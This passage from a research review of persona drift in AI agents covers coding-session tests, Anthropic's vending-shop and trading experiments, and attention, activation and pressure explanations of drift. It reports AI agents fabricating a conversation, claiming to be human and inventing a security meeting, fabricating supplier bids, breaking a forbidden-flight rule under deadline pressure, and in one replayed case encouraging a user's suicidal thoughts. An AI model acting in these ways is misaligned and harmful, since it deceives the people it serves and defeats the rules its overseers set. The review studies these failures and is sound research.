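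A gap of 0.165 is equivalent to one reply in six losing a single point. The sign of so small a difference could depend on whether a judge counts a remark such as "I find Python interesting" as hedging or as a preference. The judges mostly agreed where the shift was larger. In a check on 19 models from the first comparison, scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both gave an average gap of 0.32. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one judge's scores initially gave a gap of 0.80 and the other's −0.20, but these were based on only five replies per history. With 125 replies per history, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82.

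The order of the models was also stable, with all five judge families placing Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a further test of newer models in September 2026, the primary judge found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, the largest in the study, but only 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. There is good evidence that some models change their manner markedly after real agent work and that others hardly change. The evidence on how much a typical model drifts is poor, particularly when the reported shift is only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

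### What the anchor exchange restores

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift with an *anchor*, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once before the question. The first message tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and the reply acknowledges this. The second message asks for a bare command, and the reply provides one. The anchor raised the scores of nearly all 23 models almost to the top of the scale.

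To find out which part of the exchange mattered, the researchers replaced its content with unrelated requests in the same format. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

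Inserting an exchange about converting kilometres to metres produced about a third of the anchor's improvement, so part of the effect comes from any short, disciplined interruption and the rest depends on the persona content. The persona content made little difference to how well the model followed output formats. In four tests with strict rules that the anchor had never mentioned, such as writing ten words backwards in capitals, the model passed 82.1 per cent of the time with no insertion, 90.2 per cent with the anchor and 89.4 per cent with the unit conversions.

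"Restore" overstates the anchor's effect on the persona score. Claude Opus 4.1 had not drifted, yet its score rose from 0.88 after the filler to 2.77 with the anchor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.00, twice its score after the filler. The anchor is an instruction that the model has no preferences, and the questions then ask about preferences, so a high score may show only that the model obeyed a recent instruction. The anchor would not suit a firm that wants its assistant to be warm and opinionated.

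Claude Sonnet 5 still scored near the top when about 100 further messages separated the anchor from the question, whereas scores after a reminder of the session's original goal fell back towards the untreated level. The anchor stayed in the context during that time, unlike the reminders in the ADHD conversations, which the software removed after one reply.

### How Paul's persona went missing

In the coding sessions, the researchers controlled all the text that the model read. Users who watch a live agent's persona change usually have no such control and see only the conversation, which can badly mislead them. One example is "Paul", a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness called OpenClaw.

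The agent Paul received scheduled messages, called heartbeats, telling it to check whether anything needed attention. If nothing did, it replied with a short code for the software. After a series of these checks, its user greeted it on the chat service Discord. The agent answered as though Paul were a third party and said it could not reach the user there. The user pointed out that they were reading its message on Discord, and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

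Fraile Navarro at first suspected that repeated mechanical exchanges had gradually displaced the persona, and the transcript fitted this explanation well. He rebuilt the original prompts, tool outputs and history and ran the same model on them. He also replayed the recovered conversation word for word. The persona did not fail in any of the 46 trials.

#### What the harness sent

In all of those trials, the persona was in the system prompt, but the real Paul's harness left it out whenever it resumed a session. Fraile Navarro found this fault in the source code and confirmed it by logging every request from the harness to the model. The system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing part was exactly the added text, while all 21 messages of the history were still there.

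In the comparison mentioned earlier, he ran 40 sessions with the fault and 20 without it, each with 1, 3, 7 or 15 automatic checks before the greeting. A session counted as a failure if the agent's reply contained the code meant for the software, or if the agent did not recognise the Discord channel or treated Paul as somebody else. Of the 40 sessions with the fault, 37 failed, including all ten with a single check. None of the 20 sessions without the fault failed.

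The number of checks affected how the agents failed more than how often. After one check, half of the agents replied to the greeting with only the code. After 15, none did, and more of them explained at length that the message was not for them. The persona was just as absent after the first check, though someone who read only the longer conversations might have mistaken these fluent refusals for growing confusion.

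When Fraile Navarro restored the persona for the greeting, all ten sessions recovered. In five more conversations, he started with the persona, removed it for one turn and restored it on the next, and the agent went back to speaking as Paul every time. A conversation full of Paul's character could also sustain the persona for a while. Together, these results suggest that the history and the system prompt each help keep the agent in character. An automatic check helps little because it contains nothing about Paul, though the experiment does not separate the effect of this missing content from the effect of the check being automatic.

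#### Recovery in manner only

The original agent had seemed to recover after the user objected. In the experiment, the objection restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In one of the others, the agent classified the objection as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, and answered with the code again.

Fraile Navarro then took 18 agents that had apparently recovered and asked each one who the user was talking to. One still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group. The other recovered agents spoke as Claude, and some added that "Paul" was the name of the bot. These figures use a scoring rule that he revised after the coders disagreed about replies in which the agent claimed to be Paul and also named the underlying model. The revision made little difference, since the original rule gave 0 of 18 for the recovered agents and 15 of 17 for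 the control group.

The question tests which name the agent connects with "I", not whether the recovered agents had also lost Paul's manner or would have made different decisions. The switch to Claude may not come entirely from training, because the remaining system prompt contained the instructions of a harness whose own assistant is called Claude. The experiments cover only one model. They also do not rule out slower changes over weeks, because Fraile Navarro compressed the scheduled checks into a shorter period.

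These records do show that apparent drift can be a software fault. The visible conversation gave no way to tell whether the persona had faded or the harness had stopped sending it. The suddenness of the change would not have identified the cause either, because some models also shifted suddenly in the coding sessions, where no text was missing. The request log showed that the harness had stopped sending the persona. Users of other harnesses have reported the same loss of instructions in resumed sessions, and three months after the incident somebody independently reported it in OpenClaw. OpenClaw now resends the persona on every turn by default, but the old behaviour remains available as an option.

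### A shop run for profit

Paul's user wanted company and help, and the agent had little to gain or lose. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, run with the evaluation firm Andon Labs and published in June 2025, put an agent under a commercial incentive. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius by the staff, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its system prompt made it the owner of a vending machine, with instructions to generate profits and a warning that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from suppliers and dealt with customers on Slack. Because the full history would not fit in its context, it kept notes, such as its balance and expected cash flow.

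Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to take advantage of it. They persuaded it to issue many discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Claudius also passed up easy profits when no customer was pressuring it. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

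One exchange looks more like a change over time. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99 per cent of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The new policy may have been lost from the context or the agent's notes, or Claudius may have been trying to please people both times, first the employee who criticised discounts and then those who wanted one. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. That would be a constant flaw in the shopkeeper persona, present from the first day. The published account describes individual episodes and gives no weekly discount rates, so it is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

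#### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television series. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

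Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent many emails to the company's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It passed this explanation on to employees and went back to ordinary business.

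This episode counts as persona drift by this report's definition. Claudius had behaved for weeks as the "digital agent" its system prompt described, then stopped doing so for about a day. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The prompt may have caused some confusion by also giving the agent a name, an email address and a home office. The researchers had also told it that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. The invented conversation with Sarah may have contributed too, because each claim that stays in the context makes it easier to add another. As in Paul's case, the harness may also have delivered faulty text, but the account includes no log to check this.

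A single uncontrolled case can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens. In this case, a model with an ordinary business prompt claimed to be a person without any experimenter asking it to, then returned to its role without any reported change to its instructions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 users. Systematic monitoring on that scale could begin to produce a rate, provided that the firm recorded uneventful weeks as carefully as strange ones. Identifying a cause would require running the same history again with one element changed, as Fraile Navarro did.

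### A second phase with everything changed

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a much more successful shop. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic had switched Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and browse the web for prices. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment.

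After the manager, Seymour, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But pressure from above may not have made the shopkeeper firmer. Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and since it refused more than a hundred, it must have approved more than 800. Refunds also tripled and store credit doubled, so some of the generosity had only changed form. A study that counted only discounts would have missed this. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of its manager.

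No one can say which change improved the business, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and customers grew tired of asking for deals. Those who persisted found other weaknesses in Claudius. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager. After further suggestions, Claudius announced that a human colleague called Mihir was the new chief executive.

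The two agents also lost their businesslike manner when unsupervised. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour had messaged each other all night, ending in all-caps talk of "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same underlying model. In Ko and Geiping's debates, copies of one model also settled into a shared style. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the overnight exchanges, although the company again made other changes during the same period.

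Newer Claude models have not been as generous in business. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, in which agents compete for a year of simulated time. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of 11,182 dollars, and fabricated bids from suppliers. Unlike the office shop, the simulation has no real customers, but the result suggests that the generosity seen in 2025 was a feature of particular models and prompts. The newer behaviour also departs from a persona such as "honest shop owner", but through dishonesty rather than excessive generosity.

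### Parallel markets with assigned styles

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to an experiment. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the version whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

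Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would bargain hard. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but their higher asking prices accounted for almost all of the difference. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price buyers paid. The choice of model did affect prices, with items selling for $2.68 more when Opus sold them and costing $2.45 less when Opus bought them. The median price in the market was $12.

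The comparison between models is stronger than the one between styles, because participants were assigned a model at random but chose their own style. People who ask for a ruthless agent may also own different things and want different prices for them. Still, the instructions showed clearly in what the agents wrote and much less in what they agreed to, which resembles the gap between self-description and behaviour that Han and colleagues found with questionnaires.

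One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent kept up the drawl while advertising a toy dog and haggling over a folding bicycle, for which it offered $55 and paid $65. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for replying late and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human who writes online. The slip resembles the promise to deliver goods while wearing a blazer. Anthropic ran four markets with the same participants, so it could have counted how often such slips recurred, but it describes only this example.

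## Explanations of drift and measurements inside the model

Fraile Navarro could explain Paul's change of identity because a log showed that the harness had stopped sending the persona. In most of the other experiments, the persona instruction stayed in the context and the model's behaviour moved away from it anyway. Some explanations of this concern how a model combines text from different parts of its context, while others concern the character that training gave it or the situation in which it has to act. They make different predictions about the speed and direction of drift and about the effect of a reminder.

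### Attention decay

A language model represents every token in its context as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and updates these numbers layer by layer. In each layer, components called *attention heads* let a token draw information from earlier tokens. A head gives each earlier token j a relevance score, s_j, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

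A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. Suppose that a persona instruction has 100 tokens. Its share of the attention falls as the conversation grows, even if every token of the instruction scores two points higher than every token of the conversation:

| Tokens of conversation | Instruction's share with equal scores | Share if it scores 2 points higher |
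|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 88% |
| 900 | 10% | 45% |
| 9,900 | 1% | 7% |

Li and colleagues proposed *attention decay* to explain why chatbots stopped following their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. They measured the prompt's share of attention by adding up the weights on it in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Attention spreading evenly over a longer text would not produce this pattern, because the model's own words would dilute the prompt as much as its partner's.

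One mathematical explanation of drift treats each token's activations as a vector. In a simplified model, text that the model generates from its prompt stays within the narrow cone of directions that the prompt's tokens occupy. A conversation partner's text can point in other directions, which widens the cone, so the prompt's directions make up a smaller part of it. The proof leaves out some components of real models, including the layers that process each token separately.

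The link between this measurement and behaviour is weak. Li and colleagues plotted a single head of a 7-billion-parameter model but measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. They say the evidence shows only that the two declines occur together.

#### Raising the prompt's share

They then tried to reduce drift by giving the system prompt more attention. If π is the prompt's share, their method, *split-softmax*, replaces it with:

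π′ = π^k, where k is between 0 and 1

With k = 0.5, a share of 10 per cent becomes 32 per cent, and the weights on all other tokens shrink to compensate. The researchers compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt during the conversation, and with running the model with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. All three methods made the model less accurate on a general knowledge test. When the loss of accuracy was equal, split-softmax kept the chatbot to its instructions at least as well as the other two. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later on.

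This suggests that attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it, but not that falling attention caused the drift, since extra attention might equally help a model that had followed its prompt poorly from the first round.

#### The prompt's trace in later text

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured what remains of a prompt in the model's activations. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by exactly the same text, and compared the activations at the same points in that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly according to a power law:

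difference ∝ t^(−α)

Here t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. If α is 0.6, the trace loses about a third of its strength whenever the text doubles in length, and three quarters whenever it grows tenfold, so it fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The trace faded at the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed by one word.

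To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang increased the weight on each prompt token in proportion to the length of the text. This lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in a late layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. As a placebo, the same boost was applied to the first tokens after the prompt, which lowered α only to 0.53. A correction tuned separately for each head stopped the fading or slightly reversed it, but made the model much worse at predicting text. This is better causal evidence than Li and colleagues had, though it comes from very small models without chat training.

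Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to a prompt's influence. Trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and on punctuation within the prompt, although these carry no information specific to that prompt. Information from the prompt can also reach a token indirectly, through the tokens in between. A falling share of attention, like the one Li and colleagues plotted, therefore does not imply an equal loss of influence. In a preliminary run, the trace faded about as fast over text the model had written itself as over human text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a partner's words weaken the prompt.

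*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) combines attention to the prompt with the distance between the current activations and those at the end of the prompt. This measure requires only a single run, but the distance might also grow when a model changes topic while still obeying its instructions. Xiang's comparison of two prompts avoids that problem.

#### Does more attention help in conversation?

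Xiang told a small Qwen chat model to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A moderate boost to the prompt raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent. The effect was less clear in eight-turn conversations, where a larger Qwen model received its requests in English. The model kept replying in French throughout 78 per cent of conversations without a boost and 91 per cent under the best setting, a difference of four conversations out of the 32 in each condition.

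A constant boost to attention worked about as well as one that grew with the text. If dilution were the main reason for the failures, the growing boost should have worked better late in the conversation. The extra attention also had a side effect in long single replies from the larger model, where the share that discussed the instruction itself in the second half rose from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent.

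Generated text can preserve some properties of a prompt after the prompt's direct influence has faded. In a small test with freely generated text, a classifier could no longer tell which of two prompts had produced a passage when the prompts differed in detail, wording or genre. It could still identify the prompt's language in more than 80 per cent of cases after 512 tokens, because each sentence in French makes another one more likely. A persona that shows clearly in every reply could last in the same way, as Paul's did for a while without its instruction. If the persona rarely shows, the model would be continuing a growing history of neutral replies.

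### Bounded drift

Attention decay might suggest that behaviour keeps getting worse as a conversation grows. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each possible next token, q, with those of a reference model, p. The reference was GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same history. Their measure of divergence is:

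D = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

D is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities. If the reference model gives two possible words 50 per cent each and the tested model gives them 90 and 10 per cent, D is 0.37.

The divergence then changes from one turn to the next according to:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The function g is a systematic push, η_t is random variation and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. In the simplest version, g(D) = a + b·D. If b is negative, the push weakens as D rises and reaches zero at D* = −a/b.

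In an invented example without random variation, a = 6 and b = −0.4, so D* is 15. The first column below starts at a divergence of 5, and the other two start at 15. One of those two has a single reminder that removes 5 points, and the other has a reminder at every turn that removes 2 points.

| Turn | No reminder | One reminder | Reminder every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
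| 2 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Long run | 15.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |

Only the continuing reminders lower the level at which the process settles. A single reminder could have the same lasting effect if it stayed in the context and kept influencing the model.

#### What the fitted values mean

Dongre and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. In the first, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as three bullet points and an academic tone, while the user increasingly asked for a casual style and personal anecdotes. In the second, three open models played shop or airline customers who each had their own goal and manner. The customers' divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. It also raised a judge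 model's rating of how well they kept to their profile and goal from below 2.9 to at least 3.3 out of 5.

Dongre and colleagues looked for a force pulling the models back by fitting the line a + b·D to the changes in D between turns. The last column below shows 1 + b, calculated from their figures. This is how much the next value of D rises when the present value is one point higher.

| Model in the rewriting task | b | Estimated level | Effect of present value on next |
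|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reminders | −1.05 | 14.8 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reminders | −1.43 | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 | −1.44 |

All the slopes are negative, which the researchers interpret as a restoring force. But random variation around a fixed average would also give a negative slope, because a high value usually precedes a lower one. If the value at each turn were drawn independently, the slope b would be −1 and the line would explain half of the variation in the changes. For the 70B model without reminders, b was −1.05 and the line explained 49 per cent. The model therefore seems to have stayed around its usual level throughout, rather than drifting and then being held back.

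The other fits do not support the argument either. With reminders, the 70B model's estimated level rose slightly, although the researchers describe a consistent fall. The 8B model's slope with reminders would make its swings around the level grow from turn to turn, so it would not settle there.

A stable divergence could even reflect a constant difference between the models rather than drift. Llama and GPT-4.1 phrase things differently from the first turn, and some of that difference is unrelated to the customer's character. The data are good evidence against rapidly growing divergence over about ten turns, but much weaker evidence that drift occurred and then stopped.

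D also doesn't capture the direction of drift, so a cautious customer who becomes reckless could have the same score as one who becomes too timid. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* gives more evidence about where models end up. Ko and Geiping had each model debate a copy of itself, then compared the spread of its final replies with their distance from those of the nearest other model. The distance was greater for every model, ranging from 1.50 times the spread for Nemotron to 4.08 times for Gemini Flash. Different models therefore moved towards different places, but a measurement at the last turn can't establish that they had stopped moving.

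### The Assistant Axis

A model might drift towards or away from the default assistant character. Lu and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. A judge model removed answers that did not express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers, and did the same for the answers each model gave as itself.

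The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between two averages:

v = (average for the default assistant) − (average for all the roles)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the assistant's average is (5, 2) and the roles' average is (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), a direction that depends only on the first number. A reply at (4, 7) is closer to the assistant end than a reply at (2, 7). The second number, which might reflect the topic, doesn't affect this comparison.

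The researchers also used a statistical method to find the main way in which the roles differed, without labelling which character was the assistant. This gave a similar direction, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near the assistant end and bards and ghosts at the other.

Changing the activations changed behaviour in the expected way. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant end and told it to act as a debugger, it no longer introduced itself as Qwen, but as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience.

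#### Movement during conversations

The three models, with no system prompt, then talked to simulated users for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations for each of four subjects. In conversations about coding and writing, they moved slightly but stayed within the usual range of the assistant. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved much further away. This happened with all three models and with each of the three models that played the users.

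The model's position depended mainly on what the user had just said. The content of the latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had changed since the previous reply. If drift mostly accumulated over the conversation, the latest message should have predicted the model's position less well. The evidence is not conclusive, because a user's messages depend on the earlier conversation and may also become more intense.

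One example shows that a model can return to the assistant end after drifting away. Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen to play a broker of illegal insider information, which moved it far from that end. Ordinary requests for explanations and advice gradually brought it back. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

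Across all roles, greater distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). Distance is not a measure of harm, though, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far away and the demon gave more harmful answers.

#### Limiting the movement

To keep a model near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position, τ, and corrected any activations h that fell below it:

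h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The position along the axis is ⟨h, v⟩, where v has length 1. If τ is 2 and the position is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis to bring it up to 2. A position of 3 stays as it is. The researchers call this *activation capping* and had to apply it in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assigned a dangerous persona, without a loss of performance on four tests of ability. These personas were harmful from the first turn, so the main numerical test did not measure gradual drift. The evidence on drift is a few replayed conversations. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

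Capping suits a developer who wants the default assistant, but it could be counterproductive for an assigned persona. When capped, Qwen still accepted the role of the insider broker but steered requests towards legal alternatives, so it played the role less faithfully. Even a harmless persona, such as a rude customer in a training exercise, might become too polite.

#### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. These are directions in activation space for individual traits, such as sycophancy. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers find each vector from a description of the trait and can then use it to monitor or change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to detect changes in character caused by further training.

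The Assistant Axis applies a similar method to a whole character, so it could miss a change that a trait vector would reveal. If a simulated investor became less cautious but no more or less like an assistant, its position on the axis would stay the same. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main difference was again between assistant-like traits, such as calm and conscientious, and traits such as flippant and bitter. The two methods therefore overlap, but a study of an assigned persona would need vectors for the traits in that persona's description.

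#### Can a direction change its meaning?

Both methods assume that a direction found in short answers still represents the same thing late in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple questions, then replayed conversations in which a model claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god.

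The direction still separated true from false answers about basic science, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, so that answers the model had originally represented as false were now represented as true. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the representation swung back and forth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents whatever fits its role in the conversation. They also found that pushing activations along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

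They tested directions for truth and ethics, not the Assistant Axis. Replaying conversations with capping offers some reassurance, because corrections along the axis still made late replies more assistant-like. But it is safer to interpret a falling position on the axis as drift when the replies change too.

### Accumulated pressure

An agent can also break its instructions because they have become harder to follow. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, call this *agentic pressure*. The agent may run out of time or money, its tools may fail, or a user may stress the consequences of failure. The agent then reinterprets a rule as optional.

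A companion paper by Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), *Agentic Pressure*, expresses the idea as a ratio:

P_t = σ( (W_t / r_t) · M_t )

W_t is the work left to do, r_t the remaining resources and M_t the user's urgency, while σ describes how sensitive the model is. An agent with 10 steps of work and 20 steps left has a W_t/r_t ratio of 0.5. If failed searches leave it with 12 steps of work and 8 steps to do it in, the ratio rises to 1.5. The agent breaks the rule once the pressure outweighs the penalty. The researchers present the equations as a conceptual description, not as a way to calculate an agent's behaviour.

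#### The experiments

In a preliminary study, agents planned journeys over more than 50 steps, or with tools that sometimes failed. Both changes reduced the share of requirements they met. The main experiment covered travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. Jiang and Tang set rules that conflicted with the user's goal, sometimes so completely that the right response was to refuse. They then compared agents under low and high pressure:

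| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |

One agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. When it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it booked a flight "as an exception". When the obstacles were the same but the task wasn't urgent, it refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

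Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents trade safety for success. The results for GPT-4o fit this, but success rose in only two of the five models and fell or hardly changed in the others. They also argue that stronger models are better at justifying violations, but their evidence is scores assigned by GPT-4o, which rated its own reasoning highest of the five.

Even with the rules stated prominently and repeatedly, GPT-4o's compliance fell by 17 percentage points. Keeping urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the agent that makes the plan reduced the fall from 22 to 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues report the same figures, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

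#### An explanation or a new name?

The researchers call the fall in compliance "normative drift", but their main comparison is between two conditions, not between early and late steps. If an agent would have booked the flight at step 1 had it known about the trains, then it discovered the conflict late but did not change during the task. The preliminary study varies task length, but a longer task also adds text, so attention decay could explain that result equally well.

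The theory adds something in the Tokyo example by identifying urgency as a condition that changes the outcome when the obstacles stay the same. But the theory becomes circular when researchers infer the pressure from the violation that the pressure is supposed to explain. To predict drift, researchers would have to measure the remaining options and resources independently and show that violations follow from them.

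Persona drift also depends on whether the new behaviour is out of character. Booking the forbidden flight under the same pressure would count as drift for a strict compliance officer, but not for a people-pleasing travel agent, who might well book it.

### How the predictions compare

| Explanation | Shape over time | Direction | Effect of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | Fast at first, then slower | Away from the instruction, towards whatever the newer text suggests | Helps until new text dilutes it |
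| Bounded drift | Approaches a stable level | Not specified | Lowers the level only while it keeps acting |
| Movement relative to the default assistant | Follows the content, so it can reverse quickly | Depends on the conversation | An ordinary practical request may work as well |
| Accumulated pressure | Little change until a threshold | Towards the goal | Repeating the rule helps little, while removing the pressure helps more |

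Attention decay fits the ADHD conversations of Leins and colleagues fairly well, since the decline was steepest near the beginning and reminders wore off soon after they left the context. But simple dilution does not explain why instructions about the faded behaviour worked so much better than repeating the whole persona, or why meaningless text usually caused less drift than real history of the same length in the trading study by Arike and colleagues. In the placebo control in *FinPersona-Bench*, the content of the added text also mattered more than its presence. Attention decay most clearly fails to fit the therapy-like conversations, where the models had no system prompt that could lose attention.

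Bounded drift fits the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, where most of the shift came early and little changed afterwards. It fits the ADHD student less well, whose symptoms were still declining after 28 turns. They might have levelled off in a longer conversation, but any score with a minimum of zero must eventually stop falling. The theory doesn't specify where drift will level off or how long that will take, so it describes the pattern better than it explains it.

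A return to the default assistant explains why the fictional characters faded over long dialogues and why Paul switched to Claude. But models do not always drift towards the default assistant, since those without an assigned persona move away from it. Dependence on the latest message does not explain all of the fading either, because question order could not easily account for the decline in the everyday-task dialogues.

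Accumulated pressure is most plausible as an explanation of drift when an agent has a goal and a deadline. In the study by Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted noticeably only when stakeholders pressured it after the longest profit phase. Pressure does little to explain drift in a student chatting with a friend or a coding agent naming its favourite programming language, since neither has much at stake.

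#### Assigned personas and the default assistant

A model may infer from its whole context which character should speak next. This mechanism could explain drift in both kinds of persona, and why the same model can drift in opposite directions. A persona instruction is strong evidence at the start of a conversation, but as the model adds neutral replies, the history becomes stronger evidence for an ordinary assistant. When there is no persona prompt and the user asks about the model's inner life, the history instead becomes evidence against the assistant character. This explanation agrees with the account by Marks and colleagues, in which prompts select among characters learned in training, and with the reversed directions that Lampinen and colleagues found.

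But the account is flexible enough that it could explain almost any result after the fact. To be useful, it has to predict which text will strengthen a persona and which will weaken it. Xiang's experiment with language suggests one such prediction, that traits visible in every reply should last longer than those that appear only occasionally.

An assigned persona would still differ from the default assistant in what supports it. It depends on its instruction and its past replies, which the harness can omit and later text can dilute. Training supports the default assistant even in an empty context, which may be why practical requests alone can bring it back.

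The measurements inside models do not yet show whether a model moves towards the assistant character at the same time as the trace of its assigned persona fades. Xiang tracked the trace of a prompt mainly in small models without chat training, while Lu and colleagues tracked the assistant character in much larger chat models that had no persona prompt.

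## How to build a test of persona drift

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a shopping agent stays cautious over a long day of work. Its system prompt describes a careful person who hates losing money, and its job is to choose second-hand goods for a user. The researcher has to make several decisions before the first run, starting with which choices count as cautious.

### What counts as the persona

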